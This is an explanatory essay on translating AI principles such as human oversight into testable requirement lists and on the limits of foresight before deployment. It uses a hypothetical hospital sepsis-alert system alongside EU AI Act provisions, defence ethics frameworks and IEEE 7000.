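# Turning AI principles into requirement lists, and what cannot be foreseen before use

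## Principles, requirements and the limits of foresight

An AI principle is a general statement of what an AI system, or the people who make and use it, should respect, such as fairness, reliability or human oversight. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 20 companies had published documents setting out such principles by 2019. Governments and armed forces have also adopted AI principles. Because a principle does not include a test for compliance, an engineer who has to build a system, or an official who has to approve one, needs requirements. These are statements of what a system or an organisation must do or be, specific enough that someone can check whether it complies. A requirement list is a set of these statements, or of questions from which a team derives them.

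Anyone who turns AI principles into a list of requirements faces two problems, which are easy to confuse. The problem of translation is that a principle does not determine specific requirements, so two competent teams can start from the same principle and build different systems. The problem of foresight is that people write the list before anyone uses the system, but some of its effects appear only in use.

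### Human oversight as principle, requirement and standard

Human oversight is the idea that people should be able to watch an AI system and overrule it. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Department of Defense, included it in its *AI Principles*, which say that "human beings should exercise appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for the department's AI systems. The principles came out of a 15-month study with contributions from more than 100 experts, and the board tested the draft in a classified "red team" session, where participants look for weaknesses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also included oversight in its 2019 AI principles. As quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, they say people should exercise it in a manner "appropriate to the context". Both texts rely on the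 word "appropriate" and give an inspector nothing to measure. The board meant its sentence to apply to both combat and non-combat systems, so it could not be much more exact.

Legislators go further. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition (*Article 14*) as of July 2026, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it performs unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Some of these requirements can be checked as written. An auditor could confirm that a system has a stop button, for example. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features,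 two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it (with some exceptions for policing and border control), and the auditor could look for both confirmations in the records. Other requirements need more detail, such as how well a nurse must understand a statistical model and who decides. The duties do not apply yet, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of high-risk system.

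Regulators have begun to specify the details. A non-binding guide from Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA (2025), proposes measures for each paragraph of the article. Against automation bias, it recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces mistakes to test whether its users catch them. In one worked example, an insulin pump, it recommends separate explanations for physicians, technicians and patients, each in language that the group can follow. A team must still decide what share of forced errors staff have to catch, and whether seven in ten, for example, is enough. The chosen figure is an acceptance threshold, the measured value at which a requirement counts as met.

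A standard, as defined by the European Union (2024), is a technical specification from a recognised standardisation body, meant for repeated use, which nobody is obliged to follow. A standard can contain many requirements, but a requirement can also exist without a standard, in a contract or a hospital's own rules. Committees at standards bodies write the standards. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to draft standards on several subjects, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight as one of them. (Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply.) The oversight standard is a draft. The German standards institute's version, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has headings in its table of contents for the time available to react, testing for automation bias,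 overriding an output and moving the system to a safe state. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The British standards body's notice of the same draft, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes it as not specific to any sector, which specialists call a horizontal standard. International bodies are also working on human oversight, including guidance listed by the German institute as DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

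The same idea appears in one sentence by an advisory board and, in more detail, in a committee draft with a section on reaction times. Even the draft does not yet cover any particular system.

### A warning system for sepsis

A hypothetical hospital wants to catch sepsis earlier. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and a patient can get much worse within hours. The hospital buys software that checks every adult inpatient's electronic record every fifteen minutes and computes a score from temperature, pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. When the score passes a set value, the software sends a message to the phone of the nurse responsible for that patient. The nurse examines the patient and either calls a doctor or dismisses the alert. The software does not order tests or give drugs.

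The software's operating conditions are the places, people, tasks, workloads and other computer systems around it. These conditions can vary even within one surgical ward, which may have half as many nurses at four in the morning as at noon. Fielding the system, or deploying it, means switching the alerts on for real patients. A contextualised list is a requirement list that the hospital selects and words for this software, this purpose and these conditions.

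### Why a good translation is not enough

Suppose the hospital has adopted the principle that people must oversee its AI systems. One team concludes that a nurse must examine the patient before anyone calls a doctor. Another team, worried about delays at night, would alert the nurse and doctor at the same time and have a senior clinician review a sample of alerts every week. Both are forms of human oversight, and the draft European standard has headings for both intervention after an alert and retrospective review. The first rule delays treatment when the nurse is busy, and the second wakes doctors for false alarms. High-level principles can "host a multitude of possible interpretations", as Schiff and colleagues put it. But the hospital can settle this disagreement before it starts using the system, by finding out how long nurses take to respond at night, asking the doctors, and letting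 someone with authority decide.

Suppose the hospital has chosen every item on its list well and the system passes every test. Six months later, the nurses on one ward are taking measurements less often because they have come to assume that a patient is fine if their phones are silent. The software now works from fewer and older readings, so its warnings come later. Some patients are worse off than before, even though nobody misread the principle and the hospital complies with its whole list. Nurses still examine every patient who triggers an alert, the dismiss button works and the weekly reviews take place.

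Schiff and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in criminal courts that has the same structure as the quiet phone. A developer may build a sentencing tool with great care to reduce racial bias, but a judge may then trust it too much or too little, or value leniency where the tool is designed to favour predictive accuracy. If the developer later retrains the tool on sentences that the tool helped to produce, these effects feed back into it. When a team translates principles into requirements, it turns what it already knows and values into checks, and careful wording cannot supply a fact that nobody on the team has. Putting a tool into use also changes the conditions for which the team wrote the list. The nurses' score worked partly because they were in the habit of measuring, and the alert changed that habit.

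A team can partly get round this by writing requirements about surprises without knowing what the surprises will be. The AI Act's provision on unexpected performance does this, as does a Defense Innovation Board principle that people or automatic controls must be able to shut down a fielded system that behaves in unintended ways. The hospital could require that any ward manager be allowed to switch off the alerts, and that every ward be able to work safely without them. These requirements would be worth having, but they help only after somebody has noticed that something is wrong, and in the case of the quiet phone nothing on the list would prompt anyone to look.

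### The Collingridge dilemma

These problems are not unique to AI. The Defense Innovation Board recalled that people built bridges and buildings before civil engineering was a discipline, with many unforeseen accidents. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that the harms exist or are coming and can still change the technology. Both conditions are seldom met at the same time. Early on, when people could control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, trace the passage to page 19 of the book and complain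 that later writers cite it far more than they engage with the argument around it.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but no one could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, change had become very hard. Collingridge called the process in between entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on the first, so that changing it means changing them as well.

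Software can become entrenched too, mostly through changes outside the software itself. A technician could switch off the sepsis alerts in an afternoon, but after two years the hospital may have dropped its old screening round, reduced the night staff and trained nurses who have never worked without the alerts. Recent writers on AI tend to think the dilemma has become worse. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), continuous deployment in high-stakes sectors means that people may recognise undesirable effects only after significant harm. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) relays a similar observation about generative AI, but neither paper reports how often this happens.

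Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he recommended corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that corrigibility itself costs money, and a developer who can predict nothing cannot know how much to spend on it. Someone in 1908 who had no idea that cars would pollute the air could not have budgeted for measuring the pollution. The hospital has a milder form of the same problem. It could keep its old screening round running beside the alerts as insurance, but without some estimate of how often the alerts will fail, it cannot judge whether the insurance is worth the extra nursing hours.

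Croy argues that foresight comes in degrees. He says that nobody in 1990 could predict every effect of a move to electric cars, but people could forecast the effects much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge did not define "early" and "late" very precisely. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* supports Croy's view with evidence from some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. New technologies often bring old risks. A new factory process, for example, still gives off known chemicals that behave in known ways, and regulators have handled such cases fairly well. They have had more trouble where the risk depends on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, or where the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. This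 evidence comes from sorting historical cases, not from a statistical sample, but it is enough to refute the dilemma in its absolute form. A tension remains, and it is stronger for some effects than for others. For the sepsis alert, it is probably weak for phone network failures, which are a familiar kind of fault, and strong for changes in nurses' habits.

### Foreseen, missed and unforeseeable consequences

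From here on, an "unforeseen consequence" means an effect of real use that none of the people responsible had listed beforehand. The definition leaves open the important question of whether anyone could have listed it.

False alarms are a foreseen consequence of the sepsis alert, so the team sets a limit on them and tests the alert against that limit. Some will still occur. The risk that remains after all the chosen measures are in place is called the residual risk, and somebody has to accept it.

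Other consequences are foreseeable but missed. Suppose the hospital laboratory has very few staff at weekends, so blood results arrive hours late and the software computes its score from old values. Any laboratory technician could have told the team this at the start, but nobody asked. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that such failures happen because the knowledge needed to act is scattered among many people, so no single person has enough of it. People often attribute them instead to diffuse responsibility, where everyone assumes that someone else will act. If the paper is right, including a technician in the team's discussions may help much more than telling the team to be more conscientious.

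The list will also miss consequences that no interview or search could have revealed with the knowledge of the time. Two years after the software goes into use, a virus new to medicine reaches the city. The software scores infected patients' readings as sepsis, although these patients need different treatment.

The line between consequences a team missed and those it could not have foreseen is less clear than these examples suggest. No one could have foreseen the particular virus, but the team could have written at the start that some new illness would one day distort the score. Genus and Stirling find a related idea in Collingridge, that when people lack knowledge of the technology itself, knowledge about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid the big mistakes. However, the more generally a team describes a consequence, the easier it is to foresee, but the less the description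 helps an engineer decide what to build.

EU law draws the line at what is reasonably foreseeable. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard, adopts the AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A note adds that the misuse need not be intentional. Treating a silent phone as confirmation of good health would arguably fall under this definition. A provider might answer that such misuse is obvious only in hindsight, and the word "reasonably" does not settle who is right.

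The distinction matters because a better search before use can find consequences that would otherwise be missed, but not those that are unforeseeable. For those, the hospital depends on noticing them early and being able to change course.

The hospital's team has to work out in stages how far a list fitted to its context can make up for limited foresight. It first decides what human oversight means for this alert, writes the list, and rewords the items until someone can test them, using what help the standards give. It then looks for consequences that the list omits and calculates how much its tests before use can show. The team can check this work against systems that other organisations have already fielded, whose makers also had requirements and still missed things. It must then decide whether to switch the alerts on, and if it does, it has to keep watching the wards and revising the list.

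## Deciding what a principle means for one system

The hospital's team first decides what human oversight means for this alert on these wards. Two competent teams can give different answers, so the hospital's team needs to turn the principle into requirements in steps that other people can follow and object to.

### The values hierarchy

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed such a method in 2013 and called it the values hierarchy. It has three levels, which he explains in *Design for values* (2024). The top level is a value, a general description of what is good or desirable. The middle level consists of norms, which define what respecting the value means in a given setting. The bottom level consists of design requirements, which specify what the designers must build. AI principles such as human oversight belong at or near the top.

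The original 2013 chapter used cages for laying hens as its example. A builder can't design a cage from the words "animal welfare" alone, so animal behaviour researchers worked out what hens need, such as room to move, a nest and a perch. EU regulators then turned these needs into rules about the space for each hen and the fittings in each cage.

Two relations connect the levels. The first is that each item is there for the sake of the one above it. The builder fits a perch for the sake of letting hens rest, and lets them rest for the sake of their welfare. This relation runs only upward, since nobody pursues animal welfare for the sake of perches. The second is specification, in which each step down adds new content. Getting from welfare to perches, for example, required someone to study hens. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) points out that nobody can therefore deduce the lower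 levels from the higher ones, and more than one specification may be defensible. The 2013 chapter offers two tests of a good specification: each norm should be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together should be enough to do it justice. A cage with a perch but no room to stand would pass the first test but fail the second.

Before specifying a value, designers have to define it. Van de Poel applies three definitions of privacy to a health app to show how the choice of definition changes the design. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a time. If it means control, the app needs screens where users choose who sees what, and a database that records their choices. If it means that information flows only where people find it fitting, for example to their doctor but not to their employer, the designers must first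 find out what people find fitting and then build those rules into the app. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) say in *Design for values and conceptual engineering* that people often overlook how definitions affect design.

### Two faithful readings of human oversight

Human oversight is an odd thing to put at the top of a hierarchy because people rarely want it for its own sake, so the team can ask what it is for. Its purpose could be to protect patients from the software's mistakes, or to keep the clinicians responsible for a patient in charge of that patient's care. Both answers are reasonable, and each leads to one of the two designs that the hospital's teams proposed earlier.

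| | Nurse-first design | Joint-alert design |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of oversight | Protect patients from the software's mistakes | Keep the responsible clinicians in charge |
| Norm | Nobody acts on a score until a person has checked it against the patient | The responsible doctor hears of every warning in time to decide |
| Who gets the alert | The nurse alone, who examines the patient before calling a doctor | The nurse and the duty doctor, at the same moment |
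| Who can close it | The nurse, after recording a reason | Only a doctor |
| Further requirement | The alert shows the readings behind the score and the time of each | A senior clinician reviews a sample of closed alerts every week |

The hospital could combine the two requirements in the last row, but not those in the two rows above it. There, it has to choose whether the software alerts the doctor at once and whether a nurse can close an alert. Both designs are faithful to the principle.

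The principle mentions neither nurses nor the times of readings. The team added the times because of the laboratory's weekend delays, which it knew about only from talking to laboratory staff. Interpreting a principle therefore depends on the same scattered local knowledge as foreseeing problems does. Working from principle to requirements step by step helps a little, because the team can ask how it knows each detail it adds, but it may still not ask.

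The team can also work upwards from requirements it already has, by asking what each one is for. Suppose the vendor's standard list includes a log of every dismissed alert. If the log is meant to support the weekly review, someone has to read it. If nobody can say what the log is for, either it is useless or the team has failed to write down a norm.

### Settling conflicts

People can disagree about whether a value matters for a design, how much it matters compared with other values, how to define it, or how to specify it. Van de Poel separates these disagreements because they may need different remedies. Perhaps both teams want to protect patients from the software's mistakes and disagree only about whether a nurse can reach the bedside quickly enough at night. Timing the nurses would largely settle that question, but it would not settle a disagreement about what oversight is for.

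Values can also conflict. A lighter car uses less energy but has less room for safety equipment, and an alert that waits for a nurse's examination may delay treatment. Designers can weigh the values on a common scale, set a minimum for each, look for an invention that avoids the conflict, or specify the values differently while staying faithful to both. This last approach, which van de Poel calls respecification, suits the sepsis alert quite well. The software could alert the nurse first, and the doctor only if the nurse has not examined the patient within a set number of minutes. A nurse would still check most alerts, and the delay would have a limit, but doctors would get more unchecked alerts on the busiest nights.

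Negotiation could produce the same compromise or a worse one. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated design may reflect the views of the most powerful people involved. In a hospital, for example, senior doctors can object to being woken, but the patients who would suffer from a late alert can't take part in the negotiation because they have not yet arrived.

### Reading principles by their purpose

Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) set out a fuller procedure for defence in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*. They illustrate it with the principles of the UK Ministry of Defence, which sponsored the research and has Taddeo on its ethics advisory board.

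Taddeo and colleagues begin by choosing a level of abstraction, meaning which features of a thing to look at. An engineer interested in a car's aerodynamics looks at its shape and weight, and a buyer may look at its colour. For an AI system, they look at the steps in its life from procurement to retirement, the people accountable for each step, and the ethical risks that arise there. Very broad steps hide risks, and very narrow ones make the guidance unwieldy. For the sepsis alert, a list of steps that began on the day the alerts went live would leave out procurement, when the hospital could most easily have asked the vendor to display the time of each reading.

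The next step is interpretation, for which they borrow from constitutional law. They consider five ways judges read a constitution and reject four. Reading the exact words, or the words in their immediate context, can miss the overall goal. Historical readings rely on the intentions of an elected legislature, and no legislature wrote these principles. Comparative readings need a body of earlier interpretations, which does not exist yet. They keep the teleological reading, in which the interpreter identifies the values and rights a principle protects and then interprets the principle so that it has a practical effect. For example, a board might interpret a principle of "justified and overridable uses" to mean that, before a project leaves procurement, it needs an analysis of ethical risks, a cost-benefit analysis, and procedures that let people override the system.

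Principles may still conflict, for instance when the more robust of two systems is also the less transparent. Taddeo and colleagues then look for a rule that one principle prevails under some conditions and the other under different ones, which the legal theorist Robert Alexy called a conditional precedence relation. Such a rule can set how strictly a system must meet a requirement. They would tolerate much less secrecy from the supplier of a weapon than from the supplier of a support system, because a gap in responsibility would do more harm for a weapon. The hospital could use such a rule to choose between its two designs. The nurse would examine the patient first on a fully staffed ward, and the doctor would get the alert at once when staffing fell below a set level.

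Taddeo and colleagues want an independent ethics board to decide these trade-offs. It would include representatives of the defence institution, technology suppliers, civil society and organisations such as the Red Cross, along with experts in AI, law and military ethics. They would debate until they found a rule whose effects every party could accept as fair. Without such a board, developers may pick the most convenient interpretation, and an institution may push hard moral choices onto employees who lack the expertise to make them. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, see the second risk in American guidance. In one set of questions, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asks whether a team has identified its stakeholders, but gives no criteria for who counts as one.

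The argument for an independent board is good, especially when a trade-off puts the risk on people who have no part in the decision. However, reading a principle by its purpose settles less than it seems to. Oversight of the sepsis alert has at least two plausible purposes, and the board must choose between them through discussion. Taddeo and colleagues describe their example requirements as hypothetical, since no such board produced them. A requirement for "procedures" to override a system still has to be turned into something a nurse can do at night. Outside experts are also unlikely to know how the laboratory runs at weekends. It would be sensible for the board to choose the purpose and the rules of precedence, and for ward and laboratory staff to supply the facts.

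### Sorting NATO's principles by setting

NATO has one set of principles for responsible AI, but Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) argue in *Context is Everything* that each principle needs a different interpretation in different operations. They therefore propose sorting the contexts first. Their framework combines five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), three phases of conflict (peace, a grey zone and high-intensity war) and five types of operation (attack and defence, each with or without physical force, and support), giving 75 contexts.

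Meerveld and Lindelauf think it is necessary to decide what a principle means for each system, and transparency shows why. An underwater vehicle works with noisy signals and may have to avoid a mine within moments, so its operator needs confidence levels and explanations in real time. Satellite operators usually have hours or days to decide how to avoid a collision and can go through the calculations in detail. The form of human oversight also varies. In high-intensity combat, Meerveld and Lindelauf say, ethics and law demand full human control over weapons. People often cannot supervise every action of software that defends a computer network, so they must make sure beforehand that it behaves predictably and be able to trace what it did.

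The grid is a useful reminder that "appropriate" oversight means different things for a weapon and a network defence tool. But each of its 75 cells is much too general to serve as a requirement, and many systems with little in common could share a cell. Meerveld and Lindelauf also accept that real missions often fall into several cells. Finer divisions would give better instructions for each case, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that guidance becomes less reusable as it becomes more specific. A grid also contains only the differences its designers thought of. A hospital version might sort by ward, patient group and time of day, which would help with night staffing but not with nurses who gradually stop taking measurements because their phones are silent.

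### Whether the principles were worth having

Some critics doubt that a principle is a good place to start. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published AI principles or similar statements, and argued that their apparent agreement hides deep political and moral disagreement. Fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", which people can sincerely and rationally interpret in conflicting ways. These conflicts appear only when someone puts the concept into practice. Agreement on a principle therefore does not justify the requirements derived from it, and each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification.

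This describes the hospital well. Everyone there accepted human oversight, but the two designs are incompatible. The team discovered the conflict before the engineers had built anything, which is the main use of a values hierarchy, though it does not end the disagreement. Mittelstadt cites the 2013 chapter on the hierarchy to support the argument about justification, so Mittelstadt's objection is to stopping at principles, and the hierarchy is one way to go beyond them.

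Mittelstadt also objects that AI development lacks medicine's shared aims, long-standing professional norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and sanctions for those who fail. A hospital already has all of these, so the objection applies less to its nurses and doctors than to the vendor, whose main legal duty is to its shareholders. Where a requirement falls on the vendor, the hospital would do well to put it in the contract.

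Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further and calls the principles meaningless because a company can define "beneficence" to fit a product it has already planned, isolated because its developers work in an industry that largely ignores ethics, and toothless because nobody penalises a breach. Munn cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which telling software developers to consider a professional code of ethics made no discernible difference. Munn also cites interviews at five companies in which every participant called ethics important but said that their AI development did not take it into account.

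Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, answer the complaint that principles are too vague to use by comparing them to a constitution, which nobody criticises for being of no direct use in regulating medical appliances. They propose that the detail come from a fixed procedure. An outside board would write the ethical code, set out how to interpret it and audit the company. On each project, the company's own staff would define the principles for that context, choose tools from an approved list, and publish each decision, along with the reasons for it, when it was made and who made it. They would go through the procedure at least three times, asking whether they were building the right system, whether they were building it properly, and whether it still worked as it should in use.

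The reply answers "meaningless" better than it answers "toothless". Courts enforce a constitution, and an audit matters only if failing it has consequences. For high-risk systems in Europe, the AI Act will impose some once its duties apply. As for meaninglessness, the experiment tested how seeing a code affects developers, not what happens when a team has to derive requirements from one and meet them. Munn instead recommends measurable metrics, audits and standard documentation for datasets, but whoever adopts these must first decide what is worth measuring, which again requires interpretation. However, there is little evidence that a documented procedure produces better systems. Morley and colleagues admitted that they did not yet know whether theirs worked in practice. Three years later, Van de Poel still saw few good examples of designers handling several values from start to finish and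 then evaluating the result systematically.

### Whether ethics can become a measurement

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, objected that concepts such as fairness "cannot be codified with concrete, testable numerical metrics" of how ethical a system is. People can deal with ambiguity in a way that a mathematically defined process cannot. Even a dataset with no evident bias can become unrepresentative when the population changes.

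That is a strong argument against giving a system an ethics score, but a requirement is a much more modest claim. An auditor can check whether a nurse examined the patient before calling the doctor. The connection between this fact and human oversight is an argument, which people can read and dispute. Managers may forget the argument and pursue a high examination rate. Nurses could then reach a perfect rate by glancing at patients from the doorway, and Blanchard and colleagues expect superficial compliance of this kind wherever an organisation uses only quantitative metrics. Van de Poel concedes that there are no good methods yet for checking whether a finished design embodies the values its makers intended.

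Machine learning makes it harder to turn a principle into requirements. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax office that wants software to pick out suspicious tax returns without bias. The designers leave out ethnicity, and then postcodes, because a postcode can reveal ethnicity. The software may still learn a biased rule from unrepresentative data or from officials' past decisions, and people inspecting it may not be able to see the rule. Training it to be fair as well as good at finding fraud makes a biased rule less likely but does not rule it out. Because the software can be biased even when it meets every requirement about its inputs, the designers also need requirements about its outputs, and someone has to keep checking these during use.

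Sometimes people do not yet know what they value. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses the term "normative indeterminacy" for situations where no standard or consensus exists beforehand, so any specification is incomplete. Van de Poel gives the example of Google's smart glasses, Google Glass. Their camera raised obvious questions about recording, but people found the glasses intrusive even when they were not recording. Designers who had carefully specified information privacy would have missed this, because the relevant idea of privacy became clear only when people met someone wearing the device.

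### What a reviewer should find on paper

A reviewer who attended none of the meetings should be able to trace any requirement back to the principle. If each alert must show certain times, for example, the team might record that nurses need them to check a score against the patient, and that this check protects patients from the software's mistakes. The team should also record the source of the fact behind the requirement, such as a conversation with a named laboratory manager about weekend delays. If the team assumed that fact without checking, they should record that instead.

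The reviewer should also find the definition of oversight that the hospital chose, the designs it rejected and why, and who made the decision and when. If speed takes precedence over a prior examination on thinly staffed wards, the record should state that rule and the conditions that trigger it. It should also name the changes that would reopen the question, such as a cut in the number of night nurses. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, an account of a session with van de Poel, notes that even a small group can answer for its decisions if it records the process properly. One participant suggested keeping the record online as a living document. If the record mentions no rejected designs and no objections, the reviewer should ask the night nurses whether anyone consulted them.

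## Writing the requirement list

The hospital's team now knows what it means by human oversight and needs a list of requirements to match. It will have to write its own list rather than borrow one, because minimum requirements depend on the application, the level of risk and the people affected, as Corrêa and Mönig (2024) acknowledge in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*. The catalog sets out requirements for developers on subjects such as fairness, privacy and truthfulness. One of its general requirements is that people should have clear procedures for reviewing an AI system and intervening, especially in critical situations. This is really another principle, because it leaves open who should intervene when a sepsis alert arrives, and how.

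It can look for items in what others have written about similar systems, ask the people the alerts will affect, or use software to derive requirements from the law and the vendor's documentation. Researchers have tried all three.

### Collecting concerns from documents

The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research centre that the US government funds to advise its navy, compiled a list of questions about autonomous systems. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) wanted questions that engineers could turn into contract terms and commanders could use as a checklist before an operation. The navy already had a draft list of topics from a group of Pentagon specialists, but Stumborg and colleagues chose to build their list up from documents instead.

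The analysts read almost 200 documents. They deliberately included authors who disagreed, from campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons to writers of military targeting manuals. The documents also covered self-driving cars, facial recognition and software that helps to decide on loans or parole. The analysts noted 4,641 concerns, many of them duplicates, because several people worked in parallel and kept anything that might be relevant.

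The analysts then shortened the list. They used keywords to put similar entries side by side and removed the duplicates by hand. They deleted concerns that autonomy had not introduced, that were neither legal nor ethical, or that nobody could measure, test or otherwise act on. They split entries that contained several ideas, sorted the remaining entries into groups, and sent the result to specialists who review, test or experiment with such systems for the armed forces. Some specialists objected to items that contradicted their organisation's position. The analysts kept those items because they wanted to record everybody's concerns and had no authority to settle the disputes.

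The final list has 565 questions in 13 groups, with names such as "command and control" and "human-machine teaming". One question is "Is the IAS training data retention policy documented?" (IAS means intelligent autonomous system). An auditor could answer it in a few minutes. Another is "Can the IAS distinguish between benign and hostile intentions?" Stumborg and colleagues think a system able to do this would probably require extensive basic research.

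Each question converts easily into a contract term. For example, "Can the IAS recognize" a Red Cross or a similar symbol becomes "The IAS shall recognize" it. Stumborg and colleagues cared a great deal about this step, because a policy that nobody enforces seldom achieves its aims, whereas a supplier that fails to meet a contract generally does not get paid. The new sentence is binding but no more exact than the question, since it still does not specify how often the system must recognize the symbol, at what distance, or in what weather.

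The list is not in order of importance. How much an item matters depends on the operation, and Stumborg and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning a concern was a poor guide to its importance. Only two of the documents mentioned whether a system can recognise an act of surrender, which clearly matters in many battles. The four principles of the law of armed conflict came up repeatedly, but only because many authors restated the same law.

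They also call the items considerations rather than requirements for every system. One question is whether the system can report a malfunction to its operator. A commander who is sure nothing will interrupt communications can answer yes and move on. If the enemy or the weather might interrupt them, the commander has to reduce the risk or accept it. Making every item compulsory would rule out some systems. A disposable drone, for example, may have no way to preserve a log of its actions.

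To make a contextualised list, a programme manager goes through all 565 questions, discards those that do not apply, and divides the rest into what the system must have and what would be nice to have. The commander who receives the system inherits any risk the manager leaves. The hospital could use the same method, discarding the question about protective symbols but keeping the one about malfunctions, because a nurse needs to know when the software has stopped receiving readings.

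### What the deletions cost

Stumborg and colleagues do not give the number of concerns they deleted for each reason, so nobody can measure the loss. It could include concerns like the hospital laboratory's weekend delays, which began long before anyone bought the software. A strict analyst would delete that concern because autonomy did not introduce the delays, even though the software makes them more dangerous.

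The rule about measurement is riskier still, because people often need time to work out how to measure something, and an analyst who deletes an entry stops them from doing so. "Nurses may become less attentive" may seem untestable at first, but after some thought the team might realise that it could count how many sets of readings each patient gets per shift. The concern would then become one of the most useful items on the list.

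Other concerns can never be turned into tests. Some opponents of autonomous weapons hold that letting a machine select a person to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. A programme manager cannot act on this objection, but a minister deciding whether to buy the weapon at all may want to hear it. Keeping the deleted entries in an appendix, with the reason for each deletion, would take very little work.

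### The Pentagon's toolkit and the standing of its principles

Stumborg and colleagues made six recommendations. They wanted features that enable ethical use to be a mandatory "key performance parameter" for every autonomous system. The Pentagon uses this term for a measurable attribute that it considers critical or essential. They also wanted legal advisers to use checklists when planning operations, and they called for more research on the capabilities the list requires. Finally, they proposed that the Pentagon maintain the 565 questions as an official joint list, publish as much of it as possible, and use it to define its own principles. For example, a system would count as "traceable" if its engineers could answer yes to 53 questions about the records of its development.

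The navy was free to accept or reject all this. The Pentagon's Responsible AI toolkit works differently, and its requirements stage, as described in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, does not use the proposed joint list. A team first describes what the system has to do in operation and all the conditions it is expected to face, and translates this into functions and then into technical specifications. It assesses the risks, including indirect effects and unintended uses. It then writes its own "Statements of Concern". Each can be as short as a sentence or two and comes with an estimate of its likelihood and impact, a priority, and some options for reducing the risk. The team returns to the analysis regularly and whenever something unanticipated happens.

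A team can put a concern on the list before anyone knows how to test it. The hospital could write "nurses may take fewer readings when their phones are silent" and work out a measurement later. The team then loses less than if it deleted whatever looked untestable. But a team that starts from its own concerns may never think of surrender, or whatever the equivalent is in a hospital.

The toolkit's authority is now uncertain because the status of the principles behind it is uncertain. The Pentagon, now the Department of War (2026), issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Defense One (2026) called the department's AI ethics principles "conspicuously absent" from it. The strategy did not explicitly withdraw the older preference for human control over autonomous weapons, so commanders might interpret that preference in different ways or ignore it. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*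 (2026), President Trump in June ordered an updated directive on autonomy in weapon systems and annual reviews of key guidance on AI in national security.

Principles remain in force when a strategy omits them, but a programme manager who used the toolkit because senior leaders promoted the principles now has less reason to use it. A supplier still has to meet a "shall" statement in a signed contract. The same would be true at the hospital if its next director did not care about AI ethics.

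### Asking the people a system will affect

In 2021 IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published IEEE 7000, a standard process for finding out what people value before anyone designs a system. Each project decides what goes on its own requirement list. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how the process works. Spiekermann and Winkler advocate the standard and also helped write it, Spiekermann as vice-chair of the working group and Winkler as a member.

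An organisation begins by committing time and money and agreeing to involve a wide group of people. It appoints a Value Lead, who knows both ethics and engineering. The Value Lead guides the discussions without taking over everyone else's responsibility. The project team describes how people will use the system and visits the place where they will use it.

Spiekermann and Winkler do not want the team to start from an existing list of values, and they illustrate why with a story about students in Vienna who analysed a system that would track older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and identified privacy as the most important ethical problem. Another group had not read the list but visited the shop and talked to customers. They found that customers mainly valued getting help quickly, and minded less about sharing their location if they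 got help in return. Spiekermann and Winkler do not give the size of the groups. The second group also differed both in not reading the list and in visiting the shop, and the visit may have mattered more.

The team then puts three questions to the people involved, each from a different ethical theory:

- If many people used the system, what good and bad effects would it have? (utilitarianism)
- What would it do to the character of the people it affects in the long run? (virtue ethics)
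- Which personal principles does it touch that members of the team would want society to keep? (duty ethics)

Where a culture has an important ethical tradition of its own, the team can add a question from that tradition.

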